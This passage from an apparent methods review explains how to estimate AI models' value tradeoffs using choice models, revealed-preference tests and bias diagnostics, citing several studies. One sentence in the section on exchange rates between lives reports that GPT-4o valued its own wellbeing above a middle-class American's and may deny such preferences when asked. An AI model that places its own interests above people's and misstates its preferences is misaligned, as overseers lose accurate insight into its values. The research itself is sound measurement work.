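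Each investment's score was its expected return minus β times its risk, where risk is the average squared return. A higher β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. This difference is large enough to change decisions. For example, an investment with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% scores higher than one with 6% and 20% only if β is below 0.0071, so Qwen would usually choose the riskier investment and Ministral the safer one.

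The same results show why raw coefficients mislead. The coefficient on return was 1.482 for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's is larger because its scores respond more strongly to every difference between the options, which makes its choices more decisive, not because it values returns 38 times as much. The meaningful comparison is between their β values, 0.004 for Gemma and 0.009 for Llama, which show that Llama is more risk-averse.

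The equivalence between token scores and utilities holds for any model that samples its answers this way, even if its scores have nothing to do with the merits of the options. It therefore doesn't show whether the scores follow a stable ranking, which Buchanan and Foster examine with six diagnostics. In the open-weight models, a formula using only return and risk explained 89–98% of the variation in score gaps. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β, and its later choices matched those targets closely.

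The method applies only to single-token answers given without reasoning. If a model first writes out an argument for package B, its score for the token "B" will mostly reflect the conclusion it has just reached. The analyst then has to sample the whole response many times, even if the model is open-weight.

### What models would pay for a better hotel room

Reusens and colleagues applied the full procedure to a task where tradeoffs can be measured in money. They told three models to choose a hotel room for a user, without any information about the user's tastes. Dividing each attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient gives willingness to pay, a tradeoff rate in Hong Kong dollars. The last column of the table gives values for human travellers from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues, whose design Reusens and colleagues copied.

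| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The models weighted the view less than people did, and club access and refunds much more. Rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night, so Llama valued a refundable booking at about the full price difference between the cheapest and most expensive rooms. The human column is a reference point, since there is no correct price for a view. Some figures are imprecise. For example, GPT-4o's coefficient for the view was not statistically significant, and the estimated value rose from HK$116 to HK$365 when the researchers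 swapped the order of the rooms.

The length of a description had a strong effect. The prompt explained that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut this explanation, the value of club access fell by about half in all three models. When they added a passage about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. Some change is reasonable, because both edits altered what the user would get, or at least what the model knew about it. Still, a ministry that describes liberty in a paragraph and growth in three words should expect a higher estimate for liberty. It is safest to describe every metric in one line of similar length.

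Information about the user moved the estimates even further. When the researchers told the models that a company was paying for everything and wanted the user to be as comfortable as possible, Gemini's implied value for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. This was probably because the price coefficient was close to zero, since the prompt gave Gemini little reason to save money. When the researchers also showed it three earlier choices of the more expensive room, the price coefficient turned positive and the estimates became meaningless. A tradeoff rate therefore applies only to a model under particular instructions, and a study should report both the model and the instructions.

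### Income against years of life

The closest published parallel to the ministry's problem is *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which compares a model's tradeoffs with those of a national population. The researchers wrote 28 life stories and varied the details at random. The main character died between the ages of 60 and 90 and earned between two-thirds and four-thirds of a typical income for the job. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 then made the same 29,748 choices, before the human results were public.

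People were much less consistent than the model. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time, compared with about 92% for GPT-5.4. The researchers estimate that people answered at random 30% of the time and GPT-5.4 9% of the time. Random answers shrink all the coefficients in the regression by the same proportion, so they don't change the ratios between coefficients. Those ratios can therefore be used to compare people's tradeoffs with the model's.

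GPT-5.4 responded to income 1.27 times as strongly as people did and to longevity 1.84 times as strongly. Relative to income, it therefore valued longevity about 1.45 times as much as people did, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the model reasoned before answering, the figures were 0.89 for income and 2.02 for longevity, so its value for longevity relative to income was 2.3 times that of people, a significant difference.

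Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which story people would choose, but moved the rate at which it traded income against longevity further from theirs. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention to the most prominent features of a story, while weighing income against longevity may depend more on intuition. An agent that reasons before it acts therefore needs to be tested with reasoning turned on.

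Position bias also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. When it reasoned first, its bias ran in the same direction as people's and was about 1.7 times as strong. An analyst therefore has to measure position bias separately with and without reasoning.

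The researchers prompted GPT-5.4 to choose as a person would and treat its answers as information about human preferences, so the study doesn't show that the model itself wants a long life. An agent asked which package is "better for the country" may likewise be predicting what citizens would prefer rather than expressing its own preference, and its choices would look the same in both cases. An analyst can try to separate the two by asking in one version what most citizens would choose and in another what the agent itself would choose.

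### Utilities for whole outcomes

In the best-known study of this kind, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 one-sentence outcomes with no common metrics, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

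They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the logit model that assumes normally distributed errors. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and its own variance σ²(*x*), and the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts a gap in standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the gap is half a standard deviation and the chance is 69%. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. The procedure needs only about 9,000 of them, because it concentrates on outcomes that have few comparisons so far and similar estimated utilities.

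If a model had no stable preferences, utilities fitted to some of its answers would not predict the others. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of the choices they had held back, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy rose with models' general ability, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The researchers conclude that large models have coherent value systems.

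Later work has repeated the main result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities for seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, though the fitted utilities did not reliably predict effort. Accuracy was lowest for policies, at 92.1%. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model handles close tradeoffs well, because some comparisons are easy. For example, the options included a kayak and an asteroid strike, and almost any ranking puts the kayak higher.

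Other scenarios have given less coherent results. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave models tradeoffs specific to AI systems and found that coherent preferences were rare. It sorted the models' behaviour into adaptive, threshold-based, weak and absent tradeoffs. A single coefficient describes threshold-based behaviour poorly.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed finding in *Utility Engineering* concerns how models value different people's lives. The researchers included outcomes in which varying numbers of people from different countries were saved, and fitted a curve to the utilities for each country:

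*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people. An exchange rate is the ratio of numbers at which two countries' curves give the same utility. By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

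The formula can turn a mild preference into an extreme exchange rate. If two countries have the same slope *a*, the rate is exp((*b*₁ − *b*₂) ÷ *a*). Suppose *a* is 0.2, so that doubling the number of people saved adds only 0.14 to utility, and *b*₁ − *b*₂ is 0.46. The exchange rate is then ten to one. But if the combined variance is 1, the model would choose to save one person from the favoured country over one from the other only 68% of the time. A rate of ten to one can therefore mean that nationality strongly affects the model's choices or that the number of people saved has little effect on them.

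Forcing the model to choose adds to the problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the study's high-level findings did not replicate when the model could answer that it was indifferent. Models often give neutral answers when they can. Mahajan and colleagues found that between 48% and 100% of answers to abstract questions about values were neutral, depending on the model.

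Mazeika and colleagues partly address this. They found that a model with no preference between two outcomes often picks the same letter in both orders, so averaging the orders gives a 50–50 split. Treating these answers as indifference also made the fitted utilities more accurate. This handles complete indifference, but not the slight preferences that a model would report as ties if it could, and those are the preferences that the formula can magnify.

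The wording also leaves room for doubt, because the researchers asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer without saying that the people in the other option would die. A model might reasonably treat the options as two pieces of news and prefer the more surprising one. Utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels, but those variants all posed the same underlying question. High correlations also show only that the pattern of utilities is stable, and a small change in a utility can still change an exchange rate considerably. The direction of these preferences is therefore better supported than their size. To avoid leaving the loss unstated, an analyst who wants a rate for the ministry's agent should put both metrics in every package, so that the model can see how much of one it gives up for the other.

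### Political values

Mazeika and colleagues also measured utilities for 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions as more than 30 political figures and party averages, using prompts that began, for example, "You are Joe Biden". They compared the sets of utilities using principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which they differ most. The main dimension, which ran from left to right politically, accounted for 74.0% of the variation, and the next accounted for 8.8%. Most of the language models had similar utilities, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

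This map shows politicians as one model, Llama, represents them. Llama's versions of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, which is plausible, but its versions of Sanders and Donald Trump also correlated positively, at 0.13. Sanders and Trump may agree on some proposals, or Llama's own preferences may have influenced both versions. Voting records or published positions would be a firmer basis for comparing the politicians.

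A map of this kind also can't supply tradeoff rates. A model that favours a national carbon tax might value the environment or the revenue, or might expect little harm to growth. Its choice depends on both its values and its beliefs about the policy's effects. The ministry's packages avoid this ambiguity by stating the effects on growth, inequality, liberty and unrest and leaving out the policy's name. A second version of the same packages with the name included would show how much of a model's preference depends on the label.

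## Testing whether one set of weights fits the choices

A discrete-choice model returns weights for almost any set of answers, including answers that follow no stable ranking. Suppose the ministry's agent values a one-point reduction in the Gini at 0.1 points of growth in half of its sessions and at 0.5 in the other half. The analyst offers it one-point reductions in exchange for 0.05, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.55 points of growth. It always accepts at 0.05, never accepts at 0.55, and accepts half the time at the amounts in between. A logit model fitted to these answers gives a tradeoff rate of 0.3, which the agent doesn't use in any session.

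The analyst can find the error by comparing the fitted model's predictions with the agent's answers. The fitted model predicts that the agent accepts 72% of offers at an exchange rate of 0.2 and 28% at 0.4, but the agent actually accepts 50% at both. This check covers only the formula the analyst fitted, whereas a consistency test covers every formula at once by showing whether any single ranking could have produced the choices.

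### Choices that contradict each other

Economists usually test for consistency in how a budget is spent. Suppose the ministry gives its agent 12 billion a year to spend on two programmes, one for growth and one for equality. The programmes' prices swap in the second year.

| Year | Price of a growth unit | Price of an equality unit | The agent buys | Cost | Cost of the other year's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
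| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 growth, 5 equality | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 growth, 2 equality | 12 | 9 |

In year 1, the agent could have bought the year 2 bundle of 5 and 2 for 9 billion and spent the other 3 billion on more of both programmes. It chose 2 and 5 instead, so it must prefer that bundle, but its choice in year 2 implies the opposite.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions. If an agent's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that it prefers one bundle to another, it must never pick the less preferred bundle when the preferred one would have cost strictly less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is also sufficient for utility maximization. If the choices satisfy GARP, there is a utility function that increases with each good and that every choice maximizes within its budget. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews,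 2026) points out that a language model that passes can't fail any further test of utility maximization on the same choices.

Afriat's theorem also provides an arithmetic check. The analyst looks for a utility *u* for each chosen bundle and a positive number λ for each budget, which represents the value of extra money. For every pair of choices *s* and *t*, these numbers must satisfy

*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at the prices of *t* − budget *t*).

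In the ministry's case, the bracket is 9 − 12 = −3 in both directions. The conditions are therefore *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no utility function fits.

An agent can pass this test without having constant weights. Suppose it buys 4 units of each programme in both years, which costs 12 billion each time. These choices don't contradict each other, but an agent with constant weights would have spent everything on whichever programme gave more value for money. It would split its budget in both years only if a growth unit was worth half an equality unit in year 1 and two equality units in year 2, which constant weights don't allow. GARP therefore tests for a stable ranking, and the analyst still has to test whether a weighted sum describes that ranking.

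Real policy options also rarely lie on a straight budget line, since each further cut in inequality may reduce growth by more than the last. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) explains that Forges and Minelli extended Afriat's result to curved budgets in 2009, so an analyst can apply the test along an efficient frontier.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

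A single careless answer can make a set of choices violate GARP, so economists also measure how serious the violation is. Afriat's efficiency index does this by shrinking all budgets by the same factor until the contradictions disappear. The ministry's rejected bundles each cost 9 of the 12 billion available. Shrinking both budgets to just below 9 billion removes the contradiction, because neither bundle is then affordable in the other year, so the index is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. An index of 0.95 would mean that some utility function ranks each chosen bundle above every bundle that was more than 5% cheaper.

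*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes several other indices, which give different scores for the same two choices. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of choices that fit one ranking, here one of two, or 0.5. The Varian index shrinks each budget separately and averages the factors. Only one of the two budgets has to shrink, so the index is the average of 0.75 and 1, or 0.875. The Houtman–Maks index is more informative than Afriat's for an agent that makes an occasional mistake, because the worst contradiction determines Afriat's index.

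Economists disagree about how to interpret Afriat's index. Andrews notes that Federico Echenique has criticized common readings of it, and that it can equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected bundle cost exactly the whole budget. Drawing prices at random avoids that coincidence. An alternative measure is how much money a trader could extract from the agent. By buying each bundle for 9 billion in the year when the agent rejected it and selling it for 12 billion in the year when the agent chose it, the trader would make 6 billion in total. This measure is positive whenever GARP fails, but it can jump after a tiny change in the choices. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) describes Afriat's index as by far the most widely used and defends it, arguing that it is not difficult to interpret.

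### Budgets that can expose a contradiction

A high score means little if a low one was nearly impossible. If prices stayed the same and the budget rose from 12 to 24 billion, an agent that spent its whole budget each year could never contradict itself, because it couldn't have afforded the second year's bundle in the first year. The budget lines have to cross, so that in each year the agent can afford some bundles that it can't afford in the other.

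Even two crossing budgets make a weak test. An agent that picked a random point on each of the ministry's budget lines would contradict itself only if it bought fewer than 4 units of the cheaper programme in both years. The chance of that is one third in each year, so the agent would pass 89% of the time. Analysts usually simulate random choosers to check for this problem, a method that *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces to Becker (1962) and Bronars (1987). In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices would pass one consistency test 42.7% of the time, but would pass a stricter test that combines several comparisons only 0.05% of the time.

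Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) met this standard in an early study of a language model, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 budgets, enough to catch 99.9% of random choosers. The model divided points between two risky assets, between money now and money later, between itself and another person, or between meat and tomatoes. Its average efficiency index ranged from 0.997 to 0.999 across these four areas, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for a sample of Americans.

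The result depended on how the choices were presented. When Chen and colleagues changed the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit" without changing the budgets, the index fell to about 0.9 in three areas. It fell further, to 0.698, when the model divided money between itself and another person, and the model tended to give more to whichever recipient had become more expensive. Offering 11 listed bundles instead of a free choice lowered the index to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's consistency also fell, but by a smaller amount. Chen and colleagues did not estimate preferences from the inconsistent answers, which is a sensible rule for any audit.

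Later studies have tested other models and other kinds of questions. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applies GARP to answers to moral surveys. Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that giving a model a professional role, such as economist, substantially reduced its compliance. Andrews therefore recommends testing each role separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that results vary with the prompt, the model and its version. The ministry can therefore use an index from one prompt to support weights only for that prompt.

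A consistent agent may also be following a very simple rule. An agent that always spends half its budget on each programme scores 1, and so does one that spends everything on growth. Andrews points out that a model can also satisfy every axiom while pursuing terrible goals.

### Six diagnostics for pairwise choices

Budget tests combine many possible failures in one score. Buchanan and Foster tested six properties separately in their investment study. The 12 models in the study answered with a single letter and without reasoning. The table gives the lowest and highest average score for each property. A score of 1 is perfect.

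| Property | Requirement | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | all probability goes to the offered labels | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | identical options get equal probability | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | an option that is better on both counts gets more probability | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | a model that prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c* | 0.857 | 1.000 |
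| Continuity | the preference switches somewhere as a worse option gradually becomes better | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence | adding an option worse than both leaves their odds unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The models rarely contradicted themselves when comparing investments. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, and the other 11 models all scored above 0.95. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5, since the final comparison in each chain would agree with the earlier ones half the time. Buchanan and Foster averaged the results from both orders of each pair before scoring transitivity, so a model that sees each pair only once may be less consistent.

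Most models treated identical investments very differently, depending on the label. The reflexivity score is twice the probability of the less likely label, so even the best score, 0.836, corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. This bias does no harm when the options are the same, but it also decides close choices. In the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same position after they swapped the options. This never happened when one investment was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of pairs with roughly equal utility. Close choices determine the estimate of a tradeoff rate, so an analyst who looks for position bias only in easy comparisons will miss it.

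We can measure position bias in the same units as a tradeoff rate. In the previous section, the ministry's agent added 1.0 to the utility of the package listed first. Its growth coefficient was 0.8, so being listed first was worth 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25 points of growth. By the same calculation, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return to Llama 3.1 8B on average, and about 14 points when the model explained its reasoning before choosing. Position bias grew with reasoning in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, although in Qwen 3 8B the favored option changed from the first to the second.

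The order of the options also affects choices between real policies. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, asked open-weight models to reproduce the policy choices of adults in Chile, France and Brazil. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices. They ran these models at a temperature of zero, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. For one model, labelling the ends of the participants' political self-placement scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" also changed 20.5–28.1% of its choices.

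Adding an irrelevant third option also shifted the models' choices. Gemma 4's independence score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of roughly 2.7 in the utility gap between the two original investments. That change would move the ministry's agent from a 30% chance of choosing package A to either 3% or 87%, depending on its direction. But the score also depends on how strongly a model responds to every difference between options. Gemma's shift was equivalent to roughly 1.8 percentage points of expected return, while Llama 3.1 8B's was equivalent to roughly 4.2 points, even though Llama had the best independence score, 0.920. An analyst should therefore convert these shifts into units of a metric such as expected return before comparing models.

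A model can also do well on these diagnostics under every wording and yet have a tradeoff rate that changes with the wording. Buchanan and Foster repeated the tests with two other wordings. Ministral 3 8B scored 0.89 or more on transitivity, but its risk aversion fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both. In the earlier choice between investments with expected returns of 6% and 10%, it would usually take the safer one under the original wording and the riskier one under the other two.

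### Several rankings in one model

Other tasks have produced cycles that random error doesn't explain. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair from lists of 50 items. The models chose which person a runaway car should hit, which joke was funnier, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete.

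Their test also detects inconsistencies short of a full cycle. If a model prefers *x* to *y* 80% of the time and *y* to *z* 70% of the time, a single ranking with the same random error for every item implies that it prefers *x* to *z* at least 80% of the time. The choices of nearly all the models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, and violations remained after the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

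An agent that switches between stable rankings can produce such cycles. Suppose the ministry's agent faces a growth package, an equality package and a liberty package, and uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- growth, equality, liberty
- equality, liberty, growth
- liberty, growth, equality

The agent then prefers growth to equality, equality to liberty and liberty to growth, each two thirds of the time. A logit model would give all three packages the same utility, which suggests indifference, although the agent has a definite preference in every session.

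Chawla and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, in which each choice follows one of up to five rankings, each with a fixed probability. Given a ranking, choices follow the logit formula with a lapse rate, which here allows for AI models that decline to choose. On the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's choices, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required the equivalent of almost five. Human answers to the same dilemmas fitted three rankings. One that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the answers, one that protects high-status people accounted for 26%, and the third ranking accounted for the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did.

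A model can need several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 also needed several rankings for city populations, where Denver came 3rd in two of them and 41st in another, so part of the pattern is factual confusion. The statistical test is also limited because it assumes equal random error for every item. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance, so it can break the 80% rule with just one ranking, but it can't produce a full cycle like the one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices.

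These findings are compatible with the high accuracy of fitted utilities. The models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* even passed transitivity checks, but a ranking that predicts the easy comparisons correctly can still get the close ones wrong. If a mixture of rankings predicts the close choices better, the analyst should report each ranking and the share of sessions it applies to. For the agent at the start of this section, the analyst would report a rate of 0.1 in half of the sessions and 0.5 in the other half.

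### Numerical answers that don't add up

Asking a model directly for a numerical tradeoff rate doesn't avoid the problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Matthew Ford and colleagues tested the dollar values that six models gave for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The models were judging on behalf of a described person, so their answers may be weak evidence of their own priorities. The researchers let each item have its own dollar value, without requiring a formula to link that value to the item's features. They assumed only that a dollar off the price is always worth a dollar, then looked for the values that best fitted the average of 15 answers to each question.

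No set of values fitted well. Five models failed the test for all nine combinations of product and description, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it for four. The remaining error averaged 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 18.9–44.9% for hotel rooms. Qwen had the largest error for hotel rooms, so it probably failed less often because its noisier answers made inconsistencies harder to confirm.

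The clearest conflict was between how much a model said it would pay for each of two offers and the discount it said would make them equally attractive. If someone would pay $400 for one room and $300 for another, and both cost $250, the second room needs a $100 discount to be equally attractive. When the researchers asked for that discount directly, the answer differed significantly from the calculated discount in 41.7–87.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2.1–12.5% of comparisons, the two methods favoured opposite offers. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have been more consistent.

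An analyst can run a similar check on the ministry's agent by asking it how much growth it would give up to lower the Gini from 38 to 36, from 36 to 34, and from 38 to 34. If the agent always gives a point of growth the same weight, its answers for the two smaller reductions should add up to its answer for the larger one, even if it gives more weight to reductions in some parts of the scale. Asking each question in a fresh session keeps earlier figures from anchoring later answers.

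### Floors, strict priorities and refusals

Some agents follow a stable rule that no weighted sum can express, and GARP doesn't detect this mismatch. For example, an agent that buys liberty up to a fixed level and spends the rest of its budget on growth makes consistent choices, so its efficiency index is 1.

Suppose the ministry's agent rejects every package with a liberty score below 70. With the earlier coefficient of 0.05 per liberty point, a logit model predicts that a fall from 71 to 69 lowers the chance of choosing a package by at most 2.5 percentage points, but the chance actually drops to zero. To find such a floor, the analyst lowers liberty one point at a time and, once the agent starts refusing, adds growth to compensate. At the fitted rate, two liberty points are worth 0.125 points of growth, so if the agent still refuses when offered 4 extra points of growth, a floor explains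 its choices better than a weight does. The analyst should then report the level of the floor and estimate weights only from packages above it, because weights estimated from all the packages would depend on how many fell below 70.

An agent with a strict priority on liberty, which economists call a lexicographic preference, compares packages on liberty first and considers growth only if liberty is equal. To detect this, the analyst offers packages with equal liberty, where growth should decide, and then gives one of them a single extra liberty point and much less growth. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that the continuity axiom rules out such preferences, but Buchanan and Foster's continuity score could miss them. The score records only whether the preference switches somewhere between a worse option and a better one, and an agent with a strict priority also switches. That agent's choice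 probability jumps from near 0% to near 100%, whereas a weighted sum would produce a gradual change.

An analyst cannot distinguish a strict priority from a very large weight using a finite set of choices. If the largest tradeoff in the study was 4 points of growth for one point of liberty, and the agent accepted it, the analyst can conclude only that the agent values a point of liberty at least as much as 4 points of growth. The analyst can also report that the agent chose the option with more liberty whenever the options differed in liberty. Reusens and colleagues similarly reported a rule when Gemini always chose the cheaper room.

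An agent may also be unable to compare two packages. If it has to choose, it may pick at random, which looks like indifference. Adding half a point of growth to package A helps separate the two cases. With a growth coefficient of 0.8, an indifferent agent would choose the improved A 60% of the time. An agent that can't compare the packages would stay at 50%, even though it prefers the improved A to the original. An agent that switches between two rates could also stay at 50%, so the analyst should repeat the question with "I can't compare these" as a permitted answer.

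For open-weight models, a low completeness score can be a further sign of refusal. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the offered labels. But some models begin their answers with formatting characters, so the analyst has to check what those tokens are. If the refusals are real, the report should give their share and the range of tradeoff rates at which they occur. For example, a model might accept a Gini reduction if it means giving up less than 0.1 points of growth, reject it if it means giving up more than 0.3, and decline to answer in between. That model has a range of rates, and a single estimate of 0.2 would hide its refusals.

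## Scoring how an agent balances two goals in a repeated task

In a choice task, the agent only has to pick between packages whose outcomes are already stated. An agent doing a job has to produce the outcomes itself, usually over many rounds, so the result also depends on its skill. To infer priorities from such a task, an analyst needs a score for how strongly the agent favors one goal over the other, and separate evidence of its ability.

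### The litmus score

In the January 2026 version of *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues put 16 models in charge of four workers for 30 periods. The agent assigns the work and, as described earlier, is instructed to pursue both revenue and equal pay. These goals conflict because fully equal pay reduces revenue by about 30%. The researchers used 18 versions of the task. They call it a litmus test to distinguish it from a benchmark, in which some answers are better than others. They built similar tests for patience and for collusion between competing firms.

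The litmus score places the agent's result between two extremes: the result with the most revenue, R, and the result with equal pay, E. Each result is a point with two coordinates, revenue *r* and inequality *i*. Draw a straight line from E to R, drop a perpendicular onto it from the agent's point, and measure how far along the line it lands:

score = [(*r* − *r*ᴱ)(*r*ᴿ − *r*ᴱ) + (*i* − *i*ᴱ)(*i*ᴿ − *i*ᴱ)] ÷ [(*r*ᴿ − *r*ᴱ)² + (*i*ᴿ − *i*ᴱ)²]

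A score of 0 matches the equal-pay extreme (E) and 1 matches the revenue extreme (R). Suppose R has revenue of 100 and inequality of 60, E has revenue of 70 and inequality of 0, and the agent has revenue of 85 and inequality of 20. The agent's score is (15 × 30 + 20 × 60) ÷ (30² + 60²), or 1,650 ÷ 4,500, which is 0.37, so it leans somewhat towards equality.

This score depends on the units. If the analyst counts revenue in units ten times smaller, the three revenue figures become 1,000, 700 and 850, and the same behaviour scores 0.49, which now makes the agent look neutral.

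The score changes with the units because it is a weighted average of two shares, with weights proportional to the squares of the revenue and inequality ranges. The agent obtained 50% of the extra revenue available (15 out of 30) and accepted 33% of the extra inequality (20 out of 60). In the original units, the squared ranges are 900 and 3,600, so revenue has a weight of 0.2 and the score is close to 33%. In the smaller units, revenue has a weight of 0.96 and the score is almost 50%.

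A second agent, with revenue of 77 and inequality of 24, shows that the units can also change a comparison between models.

| How the analyst scales revenue | First agent (85, 20) | Second agent (77, 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Both metrics divided by their ranges | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Revenue in units ten times smaller | 0.49 | 0.24 |

An analyst therefore has to justify the units. A dollar of revenue and a dollar of difference between two workers' pay have no obvious claim to equal importance, even though both are measured in dollars. Dividing each metric by its range gives both shares a weight of one half, which is easier to defend, but it still treats 30 units of revenue as equal to 60 of inequality. Reporting the two shares, 50% and 33%, beside the score is safest because they stay the same in any units.

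The score also doesn't measure the agent's tradeoff rate. If the available results lay on the straight line, an agent with a constant rate would go to one end, because every step along the line would trade one goal for the other at the same ratio. An intermediate score therefore suggests that the efficient frontier curves outwards, that the agent's rate varies, or that the agent is following a rule such as "treat both goals equally". The litmus score works best for comparing models on the same task, or for comparison with another measure such as partisan slant.

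### Why Fish and colleagues added two more scores

The two agents in the table have the same score in the original units, but the first earned 8 more in revenue and had 4 less inequality. Their scores match because the projection doesn't measure how far a result lies from the line. If inequality is averaged over periods, an agent could reach any point on the line without skill by using the revenue-maximising assignment in some periods and the equal-pay assignment in the rest. The second agent did worse than it could have by mixing the two assignments this way.

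Poor work can even look like a preference for revenue. Suppose a third agent assigns tasks carelessly and ends up with revenue of 75 and inequality of 50. It scores 0.70 despite obtaining only a sixth of the extra revenue, because inequality makes up most of the total in these units.

Fish and colleagues guard against this mistake with a competency score, which measures how well the agent does when given only one of the goals. If an agent earns close to the maximum when told to care only about revenue, and gets close to equal pay when told to care only about equality, then a result in between probably reflects how it balances the two. Fifteen of the 16 models had competency scores of at least 0.90, so differences between their litmus scores are unlikely to come mainly from differences in basic ability. Finding a good compromise may still be harder than pursuing one goal, and the competency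 score doesn't measure that extra difficulty. It would help to report each result's distance from the line as well.

The reliability score shows how closely an agent's repeated choices agree with one tendency. An average needs this check because it can fail to describe any actual run, as it does for Claude 4.1 Opus, whose runs all scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. If half of a model's runs scored 0.3 and half scored 0.9, the average would be 0.6. A ministry that relied on that average would expect a moderate lean towards revenue, but would get fairly equal pay in one department and close to maximum revenue in the next.

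This split has at least two possible causes. The agent may switch between rankings from one session to the next, like the models in the previous section whose choices fitted several rankings. Or some detail of the task, such as how much more productive the best worker is, may determine which goal it favors. Running the same instance many times would distinguish these causes. If a single instance produces both kinds of result, the agent is switching, but if each instance always produces the same kind, the analyst should look for the task detail responsible.

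### Exchange rates that move with the stakes

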